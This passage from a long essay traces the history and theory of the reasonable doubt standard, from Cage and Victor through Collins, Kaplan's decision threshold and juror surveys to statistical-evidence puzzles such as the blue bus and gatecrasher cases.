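Justice Harlan wrote that a judge or jury cannot know for certain what happened in the past and can only form a belief about what *probably* happened. The standard of proof is how confident they should be in that belief, and he argued that society should set it by comparing the harm of false convictions with that of false acquittals. He thought it far worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one.

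Harlan explained why criminal courts should require more confidence than civil courts, but not how much more. *Winship* left trial judges to put the required level of confidence into words.

### Cage, Victor and the changing meaning of moral certainty

In *Cage v. Louisiana* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the murder conviction of Tommy Cage, who had been sentenced to death, because of how the trial judge had defined reasonable doubt. The judge had told jurors that it was an "actual substantial doubt" that would give rise to "a grave uncertainty". He had also said they needed "a moral certainty" of guilt, though not an absolute or mathematical one.

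These words favoured the prosecution, because if only a grave doubt prevents a conviction, jurors who have a moderate doubt may convict. The Court held that "substantial" and "grave" suggested more doubt than an acquittal requires. It also worried that the judge had spoken of moral certainty rather than certainty based on evidence.

Four years later, two men sentenced to death, Clarence Victor in Nebraska and Alfred Sandoval in California, challenged similar instructions. Sandoval's jury had heard Shaw's definition almost word for word. Sandoval argued that "moral certainty" no longer meant what it had in 1850, and the Court took the argument seriously. Shaw's contemporaries had understood the phrase to mean the highest certainty available about matters of fact, but some modern dictionaries defined it as a strong probability, and one described it as resting on firm conviction "rather than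 on the actual evidence".

A modern juror could therefore misunderstand "moral certainty" in two ways, by accepting too low a probability of guilt or by relying on a feeling that the evidence did not justify. The Court accepted that the phrase, on its own, might no longer convey proof beyond a reasonable doubt. It upheld Sandoval's convictions because the judge had also spoken of an "abiding conviction" and told the jurors to decide only on the evidence. But Justice O'Connor, writing for the Court, did not condone further use of "moral certainty" and warned that its meaning might keep changing.

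The judge told Victor's jury that a reasonable doubt was "an actual and substantial doubt". The Court conceded that "substantial" could mean real or large, but decided that jurors would have understood it as real because the judge had contrasted a substantial doubt with one arising from imagination or "fanciful conjecture". The judge had also described a reasonable doubt as one that would make a prudent person hesitate before acting in an important matter.

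Justice Blackmun disagreed about Victor. The instruction in *Cage* had also contrasted a substantial doubt with "mere caprice and conjecture", so that contrast could hardly distinguish the two cases. Victor's judge had even told the jurors that they could convict on the "strong probabilities of the case", provided these excluded any reasonable doubt. Blackmun's argument was the stronger one, but by then the Court was using a more forgiving test. It asked whether there was a *reasonable likelihood* that the jury had misunderstood the instruction, rather than whether a juror *could* have misunderstood it, as it had asked in *Cage*.

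Justice Ginsburg agreed that the instructions were constitutional but thought judges could give better ones. She recommended wording from the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts. Under that wording, proof beyond a reasonable doubt is proof that leaves jurors "firmly convinced" of guilt, and they must acquit if they think there is "a real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty. The instruction also includes a reminder that criminal cases require stronger proof than civil ones.

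This is much easier to understand than Shaw's definition. It ties the jurors' belief in guilt to the evidence and describes in ordinary words the doubt that should stop them from convicting. Jurors still have to decide how large a possibility must be to count as real.

### Scotland's third verdict

Scottish juries use the reasonable doubt standard too, but until recently they could choose between two kinds of acquittal, "not guilty" and "not proven". Both had the same legal effect. "Not proven" survived from a time when Scottish jurors said whether the prosecution had proved particular facts and left the judges to decide on guilt. In 1728 a jury reasserted its right to find a man "not guilty", and later juries kept both options.

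A "not guilty" verdict doesn't establish innocence, since it can mean only that a reasonable doubt remained. Someone who suspected a defendant but lacked sufficient proof might still find "not proven" more honest, because it seemed to mean that the prosecution had failed to carry its burden, without declaring the defendant innocent. The third verdict could therefore leave a lasting suspicion over someone the court had acquitted, and jurors had no legal definition to help them decide when to choose it.

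The *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* abolished the not proven verdict. The Scottish Parliament passed the bill on 17 September 2025, and it received Royal Assent on 30 October. According to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, the change applies to new trials from 1 January 2026. Jurors could still return the old verdict if they had heard the indictment, the formal statement of the charges, before that date. In trials without a jury, the verdict remained available if the first witness had been sworn in by then.

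The Act also raised the number of votes needed to convict. A Scottish jury has 15 members, and the minimum went from a simple majority of eight to ten. The old rule was hard to reconcile with the reasonable doubt standard, because a jury could convict even if seven of its members thought the prosecution had not proved its case. James Wilson had taken the opposite view in his American lectures, where he held that a single vote against conviction was enough for an acquittal.

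Condorcet's arithmetic shows how much the size of the majority needed to convict could matter. If each juror is right six times out of ten and jurors err independently, an 8–7 vote to convict multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.5, while a 10–5 vote multiplies them by about 7.6. Real jurors, like Condorcet's judges, do not err independently, so these figures are not realistic estimates, but they show that a court can change how much proof it effectively requires by changing the required majority, even if the judge's instructions stay the same.

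The two reforms may have opposite effects on the number of convictions. Requiring a larger majority makes convictions harder, but some jurors who would once have chosen "not proven" may now vote "guilty". The Law Society of Scotland, the solicitors' professional body, warned in *New laws send criminal justice system into uncharted waters* (2025) that the changes were untested. The government has brought in measures to allow more detailed research on jury deliberations, which may eventually show which effect is larger.

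### Define, compare or refuse

Courts can express the same standard without the phrase "reasonable doubt". English judges usually tell jurors that they must be "sure" of the defendant's guilt. Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, came to prefer this wording around 1950 because he thought explanations of reasonable doubt confused people. "Sure" is short and familiar, and it sounds suitably strict. But jurors can still ask how sure they must be, and judges have found no better answer to that than to what makes a doubt reasonable.

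Canada's Supreme Court took a more detailed approach in *R v Lifchus* (1997), the case of a stockbroker convicted of fraud. The Court ordered a new trial and said that judges must explain the standard. They should tell jurors that a reasonable doubt rests on reason and common sense, and has a logical connection to the evidence or to a lack of evidence. It cannot come from sympathy or prejudice. The prosecution does not need to prove guilt with absolute certainty, but jurors must acquit if they think the defendant is only probably guilty.

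Under *Lifchus*, judges should also avoid equating the standard with moral certainty, calling the doubt "substantial" or "haunting", or comparing a verdict with important decisions in the jurors' own lives. Victor's jury in Nebraska had heard versions of all three explanations. Canadian judges should tell jurors that they may convict if they are "sure" only after explaining what reasonable doubt means. English and Canadian judges thus disagree about whether "sure" is enough without that explanation.

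New Zealand's Court of Appeal combined the two approaches in *R v Wanhalla* (2006). It suggested telling jurors that they must be sure, and that they should acquit even a defendant who is "very likely guilty". If jurors were told only that "probably guilty" was not enough, they might think that a very high probability was. The court described a reasonable doubt as "an honest and reasonable uncertainty" that remains after careful and impartial consideration of the evidence, so its definition still contains the word "reasonable".

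A judge can also explain the standard by comparison. The American "hesitate to act" instruction compares a verdict with important decisions in people's own lives. A committee of federal judges objected that choosing a spouse, a job or a home involves considerable risk and seldom requires settling a dispute about past events. Jon Newman, a federal judge whom Ginsburg quoted in *Victor*, had given the instruction in scores of trials and found it ambiguous. It was unclear to him whether jurors who hesitate should acquit at once, or think further and convict if they would eventually have gone ahead.

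Comparing the standard with other legal standards works better. In *R v Starr* (2000), Canada's Supreme Court said that proof beyond a reasonable doubt lies much closer to absolute certainty than to the balance of probabilities. This comparison helps jurors see that the standard is high and that they shouldn't treat a criminal trial like a civil one. Still, if the balance of probabilities is just over 50% and certainty is 100%, even 80% is closer to certainty. Few judges would want a jury to convict at 80%, so the comparison depends on how jurors interpret "much closer".

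Courts can also leave reasonable doubt undefined. The Illinois Supreme Court said in 1992 that neither judges nor lawyers should try to define it for a jury, and at least two federal appeals courts have told trial judges not to define it. In *Victor*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the Constitution neither requires a definition nor forbids one. Giving no definition avoids the mistake that Louisiana made in *Cage*, and it makes sense if *Miles* was right that explanations rarely help.

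According to Canopy Forum, Whitman thinks courts have tried to turn a procedure for easing consciences into a rule for establishing facts, a project he calls "hopeless". But a rule can serve a purpose its inventors did not have in mind, and *Winship* gave the reasonable doubt standard a clear purpose. Courts have not agreed, however, on how to tell jurors how much confidence that purpose requires.

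If the judge does not define reasonable doubt, each jury must choose its own level of confidence. Juries deliberate in private and rarely give reasons, so an appeal court has little chance of discovering what level they chose. Ginsburg cited several studies in which jurors were often confused when nobody explained the phrase. In *Taking Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Seriously*, Newman (2019) still thought that trial courts frequently failed to make the standard clear.

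## Attempts to put a number on reasonable doubt, from 1968

The modern debate over putting a number on reasonable doubt began in 1968 with a court judgment and a law review article. In *People v. Collins*, the Supreme Court of California overturned a conviction because a prosecutor had misused arithmetic to show how strong the evidence was. In the article, the Stanford law professor John Kaplan used arithmetic to work out how strong the evidence must be before a jury should convict. A court could accept either use of arithmetic without the other, but critics have often attacked both at once.

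### One chance in 12 million

On 18 June 1964, someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and stole her purse. She saw a young woman with blond hair running away. A neighbour saw a white woman with a blond ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. The police arrested a married couple, Janet and Malcolm Collins, who seemed to match these descriptions. At the trial, Brooks could not identify Janet. The neighbour identified Malcolm but admitted having been unsure at an earlier police line-up.

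To strengthen this case, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain the product rule. If several events are independent, meaning that none of them affects the chance of the others, the probability that all of them happen is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor then proposed a probability for each feature of the couple. As Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, records, these were 1/10 for a partly yellow car, 1/4 for a man with a moustache, 1/10 for a woman with a ponytail, 1/3 for blond hair, 1/10 for a Black man with a beard and 1/1,000 for an interracial couple in a car:

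1/10 × 1/4 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/12,000,000

The prosecutor invited the jurors to infer that the Collinses had only a one in 12 million chance of being innocent. The jurors convicted both. Malcolm appealed, and the court reversed his conviction because of two fundamental errors.

One problem was that nobody had offered any evidence that one car in ten was partly yellow, or that any of the other figures was even roughly right. The features were also not independent, since most men with beards have moustaches. If nearly every bearded man has a moustache, multiplying by an extra 1/4 for the moustache makes the combination look about four times rarer than it is.

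The prosecutor also misinterpreted the result. At best, 1 in 12 million was the chance that a couple picked at random would match the description, not the chance that a matching couple was innocent. Tribe, a Harvard law professor who had drafted much of the *Collins* opinion as a clerk at the court, gives the example of 24 million couples. About two of them would match, so a matching couple would have roughly an even chance of being innocent. Using the figure also meant assuming that the witnesses had described the robbers correctly and that nobody had worn a false beard.

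In an appendix, the court worked out how likely it was that a second matching couple existed. If the area contains 12 million couples, each with a 1 in 12 million chance of matching, the chance that none of them match is about 37%, and the chance that exactly one does is also about 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. Because the witnesses had seen at least one such couple, the court ruled out no matches and divided 26% by the remaining 63%, which gives about 41%.

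This result depends on a very large pool of suspects. With one million couples, the same method gives only about a 4% chance of a second matching couple. The invented probabilities were therefore a more serious problem for the prosecution than the possibility of another match.

The Supreme Court of California said it saw no inherent conflict between law and mathematics, and it later approved the same type of calculation. In *People v. Soto* (1999), it let prosecutors use the product rule to show how rare a DNA match was, because population geneticists generally accepted the method for that purpose.

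### Kaplan's threshold

Kaplan treated a verdict like any other choice between two actions when the facts are uncertain. His formula needs only the probability of guilt, how bad it would be to convict an innocent person, and how bad it would be to acquit a guilty one.

Call the probability of guilt P. Call the cost of acquitting a guilty person Dg and the cost of convicting an innocent person Di, each compared with the correct verdict. If the jury acquits, it makes a mistake with probability P, so the expected cost is P × Dg. If it convicts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − P, so the expected cost is (1 − P) × Di. Convicting is the better choice when its expected cost is lower:

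(1 − P) × Di < P × Dg

Adding P × Di to both sides gives Di < P × (Dg + Di). Dividing by (Dg + Di) then gives Kaplan's rule, which is to convict only if:

P > Di / (Dg + Di), or equivalently P > 1 / (1 + Dg/Di)

Lawyers had been comparing these harms for centuries without the formula. William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If he meant that one false conviction is as bad as ten false acquittals, then Dg/Di is 1/10 and the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. Other writers preferred other ratios.

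| Writer | Guilty people freed per innocent person spared | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Hale, 17th century | 5 | 0.833 |
| William Blackstone, 1760s | 10 | 0.909 |
| John Fortescue, about 1470 | 20 | 0.952 |
| Benjamin Franklin, 1785 | 100 | 0.990 |
| Maimonides, 12th century | 1,000 | 0.999 |

The last threshold is almost equal to the higher of the two fractions that Bernoulli suggested to magistrates. Near the top of the scale, a large change in the ratio changes the threshold only slightly, so people who set it at 95% and people who set it at 99% have very different views about how bad it is to convict an innocent person.

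Unlike the thresholds that Buffon and Condorcet took from mortality tables, Kaplan's depends only on how bad it is to convict an innocent person compared with acquitting a guilty one, so anyone who disputes the number has to dispute that comparison. The same reasoning applies to any choice between two risky actions, including whether to release an AI model.

The formula does not guarantee a strict standard. Tribe shows how a juror might work out Dg and Di by comparing gambles. The juror gives the best outcome, convicting a guilty person, a value of 1 and the worst, convicting an innocent one, a value of 0. Suppose the juror would be equally happy with the certain acquittal of an innocent person and a gamble with a 2/3 chance of the best outcome and a 1/3 chance of the worst. Acquitting an innocent person is then worth 2/3. If acquitting a guilty person is worth 1/2 by the same test, Dg is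 1/2, Di is 2/3 and the threshold is 4/7, or about 57%.

Many people may hold values that imply a threshold this low. In 2022, the law professors Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell reported on surveys of more than 10,000 Americans, most of whom thought false acquittals and false convictions were equally bad. If the two errors are equally bad, Kaplan's formula gives a threshold of 50%, the civil standard. Garrett and Mitchell also found that people who rejected Blackstone's view were more willing to convict in mock cases. If a judge tells jurors to weigh the two errors by their own values, they may therefore apply a much lower standard than the law intends.

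### A ratio of errors is not a threshold

Blackstone's sentence can also be read as comparing numbers of people instead of how bad each kind of error is. On that reading, a good court system frees ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicts. Judge Jack Weinstein seemed to read it this way in *United States v. Fatico* (1978), when he wrote that a standard of 95% or 99% means we would rather let twenty or a hundred guilty people go free than convict more than one innocent person.

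The psychologist Michael DeKay argued in 1996 that a probability threshold does not determine the ratio of wrongful convictions to wrongful acquittals. The table shows two imaginary courts that each try 1,000 defendants and convict anyone they consider more than 91% likely to be guilty. Both courts judge the evidence perfectly, so 98 of every 100 defendants they consider 98% likely to be guilty really are guilty.

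| Probability of guilt | Court A: guilty / innocent | Court B: guilty / innocent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 490 / 10 | 490 / 10 | Convict |
| 60% | 240 / 160 | 30 / 20 | Acquit |
| 10% | 10 / 90 | 45 / 405 | Acquit |
| **Innocent people convicted** | 10 | 10 | |
| **Guilty people acquitted** | 250 | 75 | |
| **Ratio of errors** | 25 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 | |

The courts use the same threshold and convict the same number of innocent people, but their ratios differ because prosecutors bring them different cases. Lowering the threshold to 61% would not change any verdict in either court. If Court A insisted on ten false acquittals for each false conviction, it would have to convict about 33 of the people it considers only 60% likely to be guilty, which is not what people who quote Blackstone want.

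In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2019), a defence of numerical standards, Pi, Parisi and Luppi discuss a similar example by the law professor Erik Lillquist, in which jurors using a 70% threshold acquit about 15 guilty people for each innocent person they convict. They find the example implausible because most of the defendants whom the jurors consider only 5% likely to be guilty are in fact guilty. This is a fair criticism of Lillquist's figures, but it doesn't affect DeKay's point, because the courts in the table don't make such mistakes.

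An example from Pi and colleagues shows how easy it is to mix up the two ratios. Prosecutors charge 100 people on evidence that makes each about 91% likely to be guilty. The 91 who are guilty plead guilty, while the nine who are innocent go to trial and lose. Pi and colleagues say this outcome satisfies the 10 to 1 ratio. The ratio of correct convictions to mistaken ones is about 10 to 1, but the ratio of false acquittals to false convictions is 0 to 9, because no guilty person escaped conviction.

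A threshold limits how doubtful any single conviction may be, but the total number of errors also depends on which cases reach the court. Most scholars who want a numerical standard now avoid this problem by reading Blackstone's ratio as a measure of how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

### How a threshold changes behaviour

Kaplan's formula takes the set of defendants as given. In *Burden of Proof* (2012), the Harvard economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argued that the best threshold depends mainly on how it changes people's behavior before anyone goes to court.

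If a lower threshold would convict 50 more guilty people and five more innocent people among current defendants, Kaplan would weigh the 50 against the five. Kaplow would also consider two effects that a comparison of right and wrong verdicts leaves out, namely how many crimes the extra convictions would deter and how many harmless activities people would give up for fear of looking guilty. For example, a doctor might stop prescribing a useful painkiller because an honest prescription can resemble drug dealing.

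Deterrence also lowers the probability of guilt that a given body of evidence implies. If a tougher rule persuades most would-be offenders to obey the law, a larger share of the remaining suspects will be innocent people who happen to look guilty. On Kaplow's account, no single probability is the right threshold for every type of case, and the best threshold for a given type may be well above or below the one Kaplan's formula gives.

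Tribe had made part of this criticism in 1971. He thought anyone choosing a standard would want to know how many innocent people stand trial, how easily the state can make them look guilty, and how the standard affects the number of crimes. Kaplan's formula leaves these factors out. But Kaplow's method needs estimates of deterrence that are very hard to get, so a lawmaker without them may still have to begin with how bad each of the two mistakes is.

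### What judges and jurors think the number is

Researchers have asked many judges and jurors what probability of guilt the reasonable doubt standard requires. In a 1971 study of judges, jurors and students, Rita Simon and Linda Mahan found that about a third of the judges put it at 100%. Another third said 90% or 95%, and most of the rest said 80% or 85%. The judges mostly placed the civil standard just above 50%, but jurors placed it much higher, so ordinary people may see the two standards as closer together than lawyers do.

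For *Fatico*, Weinstein asked the ten judges of his own federal trial court in New York what probability of guilt "beyond a reasonable doubt" requires. Nine gave figures, ranging from 76% to 95%. C. M. A. McCauliff's survey of 171 federal judges, published in 1982, found an average of about 90%, though individual answers varied widely.

Each defendant faces a single judge or jury, whose threshold can be far from the averages near 90% that seem to support Blackstone. Judges in the same courthouse, applying the same legal standard, gave thresholds as far apart as 76% and 95%. By Kaplan's formula, convicting at 76% implies that a false conviction is about three times as bad as a false acquittal, while waiting for 95% implies that it is 19 times as bad.

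The wording of the judge's instructions matters too. In the Second Circuit's *Vargas v. Keane* (1996), Weinstein, sitting as a visiting judge, described a small survey of the probability of guilt jurors would require under different definitions of reasonable doubt. The averages ranged from 79.4% to 93.9%. He considered these relatively close and warned that the sample was too small for firm conclusions. In Kaplan's framework, however, the lower figure implies that convicting an innocent person is about 4 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and the higher figure implies that it is about 15 times as bad.

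The best-known experiment tested people's verdicts rather than their stated views. In 1985 Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton gave mock jurors the same case with different standards of proof. Some read the usual legal definitions, and others read only a percentage, such as 91% for reasonable doubt. Pi and colleagues report how often each group found for the plaintiff or prosecution.

| Standard of proof | Legal definition | Percentage only |
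|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | 31% | 66% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 38% | 52% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 43% | 31% |

A stricter standard should lead to fewer verdicts against the defendant. It did when jurors were given the standard as a percentage, but not when they were given a legal definition. Jurors who read the definitions found against the defendant slightly more often as the standard rose, although the differences were not statistically significant. Adding a percentage after the definition did not fix the problem.

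Pi and colleagues go too far in concluding that verbal standards have no measurable effect on jurors. The *Vargas* survey suggests that wording can matter, and mock jurors reading about an imaginary case may pay less attention than real jurors deciding someone's future. Still, the experiment undermines the common assumption that jurors understand verbal standards better than they would understand a number.

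The results do not show that jurors who hear "91%" wait until they are 91% sure. Pi and colleagues suggest that courts could correct for a consistent error. If jurors always applied nine-tenths of the stated figure, a judge who wanted a threshold of 80% could tell them 89%. But the judge would be deliberately misstating the law, and the correction would fail as soon as jurors found out.

### Courts that rejected numbers

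Appeal courts have been hostile to judges giving jurors a number. In 1983 the Supreme Court of Nevada overturned Joseph McCullough's convictions for possessing drugs and stolen property. While choosing the jury, the trial judge had put reasonable doubt at about seven and a half on a scale of zero to ten. The court said that reasonable doubt was inherently qualitative and that attempts to quantify it might lower the prosecution's burden. In the same year, Connecticut's highest court ordered a new trial in a case where the judge had compared the standard to a position on a football field.

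The Nevada judge's figure of 75% was too low, since it treats convicting an innocent person as only three times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The appeal court could have said so and suggested a higher figure. Instead it rejected all numbers, so later juries could still use 75% without anyone knowing.

Judges like to say that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, but courts have even refused to let jurors hear this ratio. In 1887 the Indiana Supreme Court upheld a judge's refusal to tell it to the jury. Pi and colleagues find it odd that courts endorse the ratio so warmly yet deny that the standard of proof has any numerical form.

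A Swedish court took the opposite approach in a parking case that Tribe describes. A police officer had noted the positions of the air valves on two of a car's tyres and found them unchanged more than an hour later. The driver claimed to have left and come back, and said that both valves had happened to stop in the same positions. The court put the chance of this at 1/12 × 1/12, or 1 in 144, and acquitted. It added that if the officer had recorded all four valves and found them unchanged, the chance would have been 1 in 20,736, which it would have accepted as proof beyond reasonable doubt.

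This reasoning is admirably open, so a reader can see its flaws. As Tribe notes, a car's wheels do not turn independently, so the real chance of a coincidence was higher. The court also repeated the mistake in *Collins* by treating the chance that an innocent driver's tyres would line up as the chance that this driver was innocent.

### Objections that apply to any grave decision

Tribe's article is still the fullest case against using numerical probabilities in court. Some of his objections concern criminal punishment, but others would apply to any serious decision made on uncertain evidence.

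He was replying to Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley, a lawyer and a statistician, who had proposed in 1970 that experts help jurors update their probabilities as they heard statistical evidence. In their example, the police find a murdered woman and a knife with a palm print that resembles her boyfriend's. Only one person in 1,000 has such a print. A juror who was 25% sure of the boyfriend's guilt based on the other evidence should now be 99.7% sure.

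Tribe first objects to the 25%, because few people have practice in turning a vague suspicion into a number. One juror may say 50% to mean "I have no idea", and another to mean "I have narrowed it down to two suspects". Pi and colleagues reply that jurors start with some assumption whether or not anyone asks them to state it. If they state it, a judge can at least warn against a bad one, such as one based on the defendant's race. This is a good reason to make people examine their starting assumptions, but it does not make their numbers accurate.

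A more serious danger, in Tribe's view, is that people will count what is easy to measure and forget the rest. Finkelstein and Fairley assumed that a guilty man would certainly leave a matching print, and that an innocent man's print could match only by chance. But a murderer might wear gloves, and someone might frame an innocent man by using his knife. If each of these possibilities has a 10% chance, the likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to about 9, and the probability of guilt drops from 99.7% to 75%. Even if nobody else in the world had a matching print, the 10% chance of a frame-up would keep the likelihood ratio at 9.

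Pi and colleagues answer that the problem is the misuse of statistics, which opposing experts and lawyers can expose. Tribe himself needed the mathematics to show how much the frame-up mattered, and he accepted that it was useful for this. He objected to using it formally in a trial, where jurors might remember the 99.7% and forget the warnings. The danger is greatest when someone calculates part of a problem precisely but leaves out the most important uncertainty.

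Tribe also warns that people may count related evidence twice. Suppose a robbery took 15 minutes, some time between 3:00 and 3:30 in the morning. One witness saw the suspect half a mile away at 3:10, and another saw the suspect there at 3:20. Either sighting alone makes guilt look more likely, but together they prove innocence, because they leave no 15-minute gap. Probability theory can handle this if jurors judge each new piece of evidence in light of the earlier ones. The calculation soon becomes too complicated for most jurors, although they can also miss the connection when they reason without numbers.

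Another objection is that numbers draw attention to the wrong questions. A palm print may help to show who held the knife, but not whether that person meant to kill. Tribe thought judges could correct this fairly easily by reminding jurors of everything the prosecution has to prove, or by asking them for a separate answer on each point.

He also worried about who decides how much weight Kaplan's formula gives to each kind of wrong verdict. Jurors who set the weights case by case might decide that wrongly convicting someone with a long criminal record matters less, and so demand less proof. They might also adjust the weights to reach the verdict they wanted. Both problems disappear if a lawmaker fixes the threshold in advance, as Bernoulli had wanted magistrates to do.

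Finally, a calculation may be correct and still fail to convince the public. If three independent pieces of evidence would each, on its own, raise the probability of guilt from 1% to 10%, together they raise it to 93%, which most people would find surprising. Tribe feared that verdicts based on such reasoning would make the law seem alien. Saks and Kidd (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Adjudication*, reply that without mathematics jurors must rely on intuition, which has known biases. Tribe allowed that highly technical disputes might call for more weight on accuracy and less on public understanding.

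### Objections special to criminal punishment

The presumption of innocence is partly a way of showing respect for the accused. Tribe thought that jurors could not properly show that respect if they had to estimate the probability of guilt before hearing the defence. He also saw no good figure for them to start from. If jurors take into account that the police and prosecutors suspect the defendant, they rely on information that may never come out in court. If they treat the defendant as a random American, they start at about 1 in 200 million, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would raise the probability of guilt to only about 1 in 200,000.

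Pi and colleagues suggest that a suitably low starting probability of guilt could give the presumption of innocence a definite meaning. They do not say how low, and Tribe's example shows that the choice can decide the case. His objection is much weaker against a numerical standard of proof, because a judge can tell jurors to convict only if they put the probability of guilt above 95%, without asking them for an estimate at the start of the trial.

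Tribe's best-known objection does apply to the standard itself. A jury that convicts at 95% confidence tells the defendant that it sees a 1 in 20 chance he is innocent and is willing to punish him anyway. Tribe suspected that this was immoral, but his argument did not depend on that. He argued that a society that announced such a risk would become more callous about false convictions, and that its citizens would feel less safe from them. In his view, a system that makes mistakes despite trying to avoid them all is very different from one that tells juries to aim for a 1% error rate.

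Pi and colleagues reply that the reasonable doubt standard has always allowed some doubt, and that refusing to state a number seems to hurt defendants. In Kagehiro and Stanton's experiment, 43% of the jurors who read the legal definition of reasonable doubt found against the defendant, compared with 31% of those who read only a percentage. Pi and colleagues argue that few defendants would mind the indignity of a stated error rate if it improved their chances of acquittal.

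The surveys also weaken one of Tribe's premises. He wrote that the system does not allow a conviction when jurors recognise a measurable doubt, and that many jurors would call themselves completely sure. But most of the judges in Simon and Mahan's study, and all nine who gave Weinstein a figure, put the standard below 100%, so they accept a measurable doubt when asked about it. A court may still have good reasons not to announce a figure at each trial, but it cannot claim that its judges have no figure in mind.

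Weinstein continued to defend putting figures on legal phrases in a case summarised in Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Copeland* (2005). He had to decide what a man charged with illegally re-entering the United States had to prove about an earlier deportation, for which the legal test was a "reasonable probability". In a comment on the judgment, the historian James Franklin proposed the more modest reform of giving a minimum figure for reasonable doubt without completely defining the standard.

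A court might say, for example, that a probability of guilt below 80% is never enough, and that a higher one may not be enough either. This would rule out the lowest thresholds judges have reported without requiring the court to declare a 1 in 20 risk to an innocent person acceptable. The main danger is that jurors would treat the minimum as the target, as McCullough's jurors might have done with seven and a half out of ten. Appeal judges could avoid this by using the figure only to review convictions and never mentioning it to juries.

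Tribe limited his argument about announcing an accepted risk of error to criminal trials, and perhaps to serious ones. A conviction condemns a particular person, who can fairly ask why the court is willing to be wrong about them. Tribe thought the problem less severe when lawmakers set a general rule in advance, because they accept the risk with no identifiable defendant in front of them. Someone deciding whether a bridge may open condemns nobody by keeping it closed, and has no presumption of innocence to honour. They still have to worry about omitted possibilities, evidence counted twice and unreliable starting estimates, but these are reasons to distrust a careless calculation, not to keep the required level of confidence secret.

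## Why a high probability may still not count as proof, from 1971

In February 1941, a bus forced Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts, and did not stop. She did not see the bus clearly, and there were no other witnesses. She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a bus line on that street. Private or chartered buses sometimes used the street too, but the bus was more likely than not one of Rapid Transit's, which seems to be all the civil standard of proof requires. In 1945 the state's highest court ruled against her. It allowed that the "mathematical chances" might somewhat favour her claim but held that this was not enough.

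If proof only means reaching a threshold like Kaplan's, the court made a mistake. The philosopher Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, calls the lawsuit "almost like a case that a philosopher might dream up". Since 1971, lawyers and philosophers have invented several cleaner cases to work out whether courts are right to ask for something besides a high probability and, if so, what it is.

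### Buses, gatecrashers and prisoners

Tribe based a puzzle on the Winthrop accident in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes a version in which a bus runs down Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind and the only witness. The Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses in town, and Red Bus owns the rest. The probability that a Blue Bus vehicle hit her is therefore 80%, far above the 50% she needs to win.

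The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen added the gatecrasher example in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers issued no tickets, so nobody can prove that they paid. If the organisers sue one spectator at random, the probability that this person owes them money is 50.1%. If that were enough to win, they could sue all 1,000 on the same evidence and win every time, although everyone agrees that 499 of the defendants paid.

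In 1979, the Harvard law professor Charles Nesson described a hypothetical criminal case. Twenty-four of the 25 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard. The other refuses to join in, but nobody can tell which one he was. A prosecutor picks one of the 25 at random and charges him with murder. The probability that he is guilty is 24/25, or 96%, which is above the 95% that writers often assume is enough for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Raising the threshold to anything short of certainty would not remove the problem, because with enough prisoners and only one refuser, the probability would still exceed it.

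Most people would refuse to find against the defendant in any of these cases. The philosopher Lewis Ross notes that psychologists have found this reluctance in experiments and call it the Wells effect.

A demand for better odds does not easily explain this reluctance. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) compare two versions of the bus case in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*. In one, Blue Bus owns 70% of the buses and there is no witness. In the other, an eyewitness says the bus belonged to Blue Bus, and when she says this she is correct about 70% of the time. Courts would normally accept the witness and reject the market share, although the chance of a mistake is 30% in both versions. A good explanation of the reluctance has to distinguish between the two.

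### Two elements at 70% each

Cohen raised another problem for numerical thresholds, which also affects ordinary lawsuits. A claimant usually has to prove several separate facts, called elements. In a negligence case, for example, these might be that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Suppose the evidence makes each element 70% probable and the two are independent. The probability that both are true is:

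0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

Each of the two elements meets the civil standard of proof, so a court that checks them one at a time will find for the claimant, even though the claim as a whole is slightly more likely to be false than true.

The court could apply the threshold to the whole claim instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* reports an objection to this. On a simplified definition, murder has two elements (causing a death and intending to cause it) and theft has four. If the probability of the whole charge must reach 95% and the elements are independent and equally probable, each element of murder must reach about 97.5%, but each element of theft must reach about 98.7%. It seems absurd to demand more certainty about each element of theft, the lesser crime.

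The absurdity is mostly an illusion, because splitting one element into two doesn't change the probability that the whole accusation is true. It only makes each part easier to establish than the original. Hedden and Colyvan (2019) defend numerical standards in *Legal Probabilism* and recommend judging the complete claim against all the evidence at once. The elements are also rarely independent, since evidence that a driver was careless usually makes it more likely that the carelessness caused the crash. Two elements that are each 70% likely can have a joint probability anywhere from 40% to 70%, and so can two steps in a safety case.

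Edward Cheng, a law professor, argued that the claimant could still win if the court compared specific stories. In the example, there is a 49% probability that the defendant was careless and caused the injury, 21% that the defendant was careless but did not cause it, 21% that the defendant caused it but was not careless, and 9% that neither is true. The first story, which is the claimant's, is the most probable. The philosopher Rafal Urbaniak replied that Cheng had split the defendant's side into three. The defendant should win if any of the other three stories is true, and together they have a probability of 51%.

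Judging the whole claim is the better answer, although it fits poorly with the practice of telling jurors to consider each element separately. It doesn't help with Mrs Brown's case, which depends only on who owned the bus.

### Is there too little evidence?

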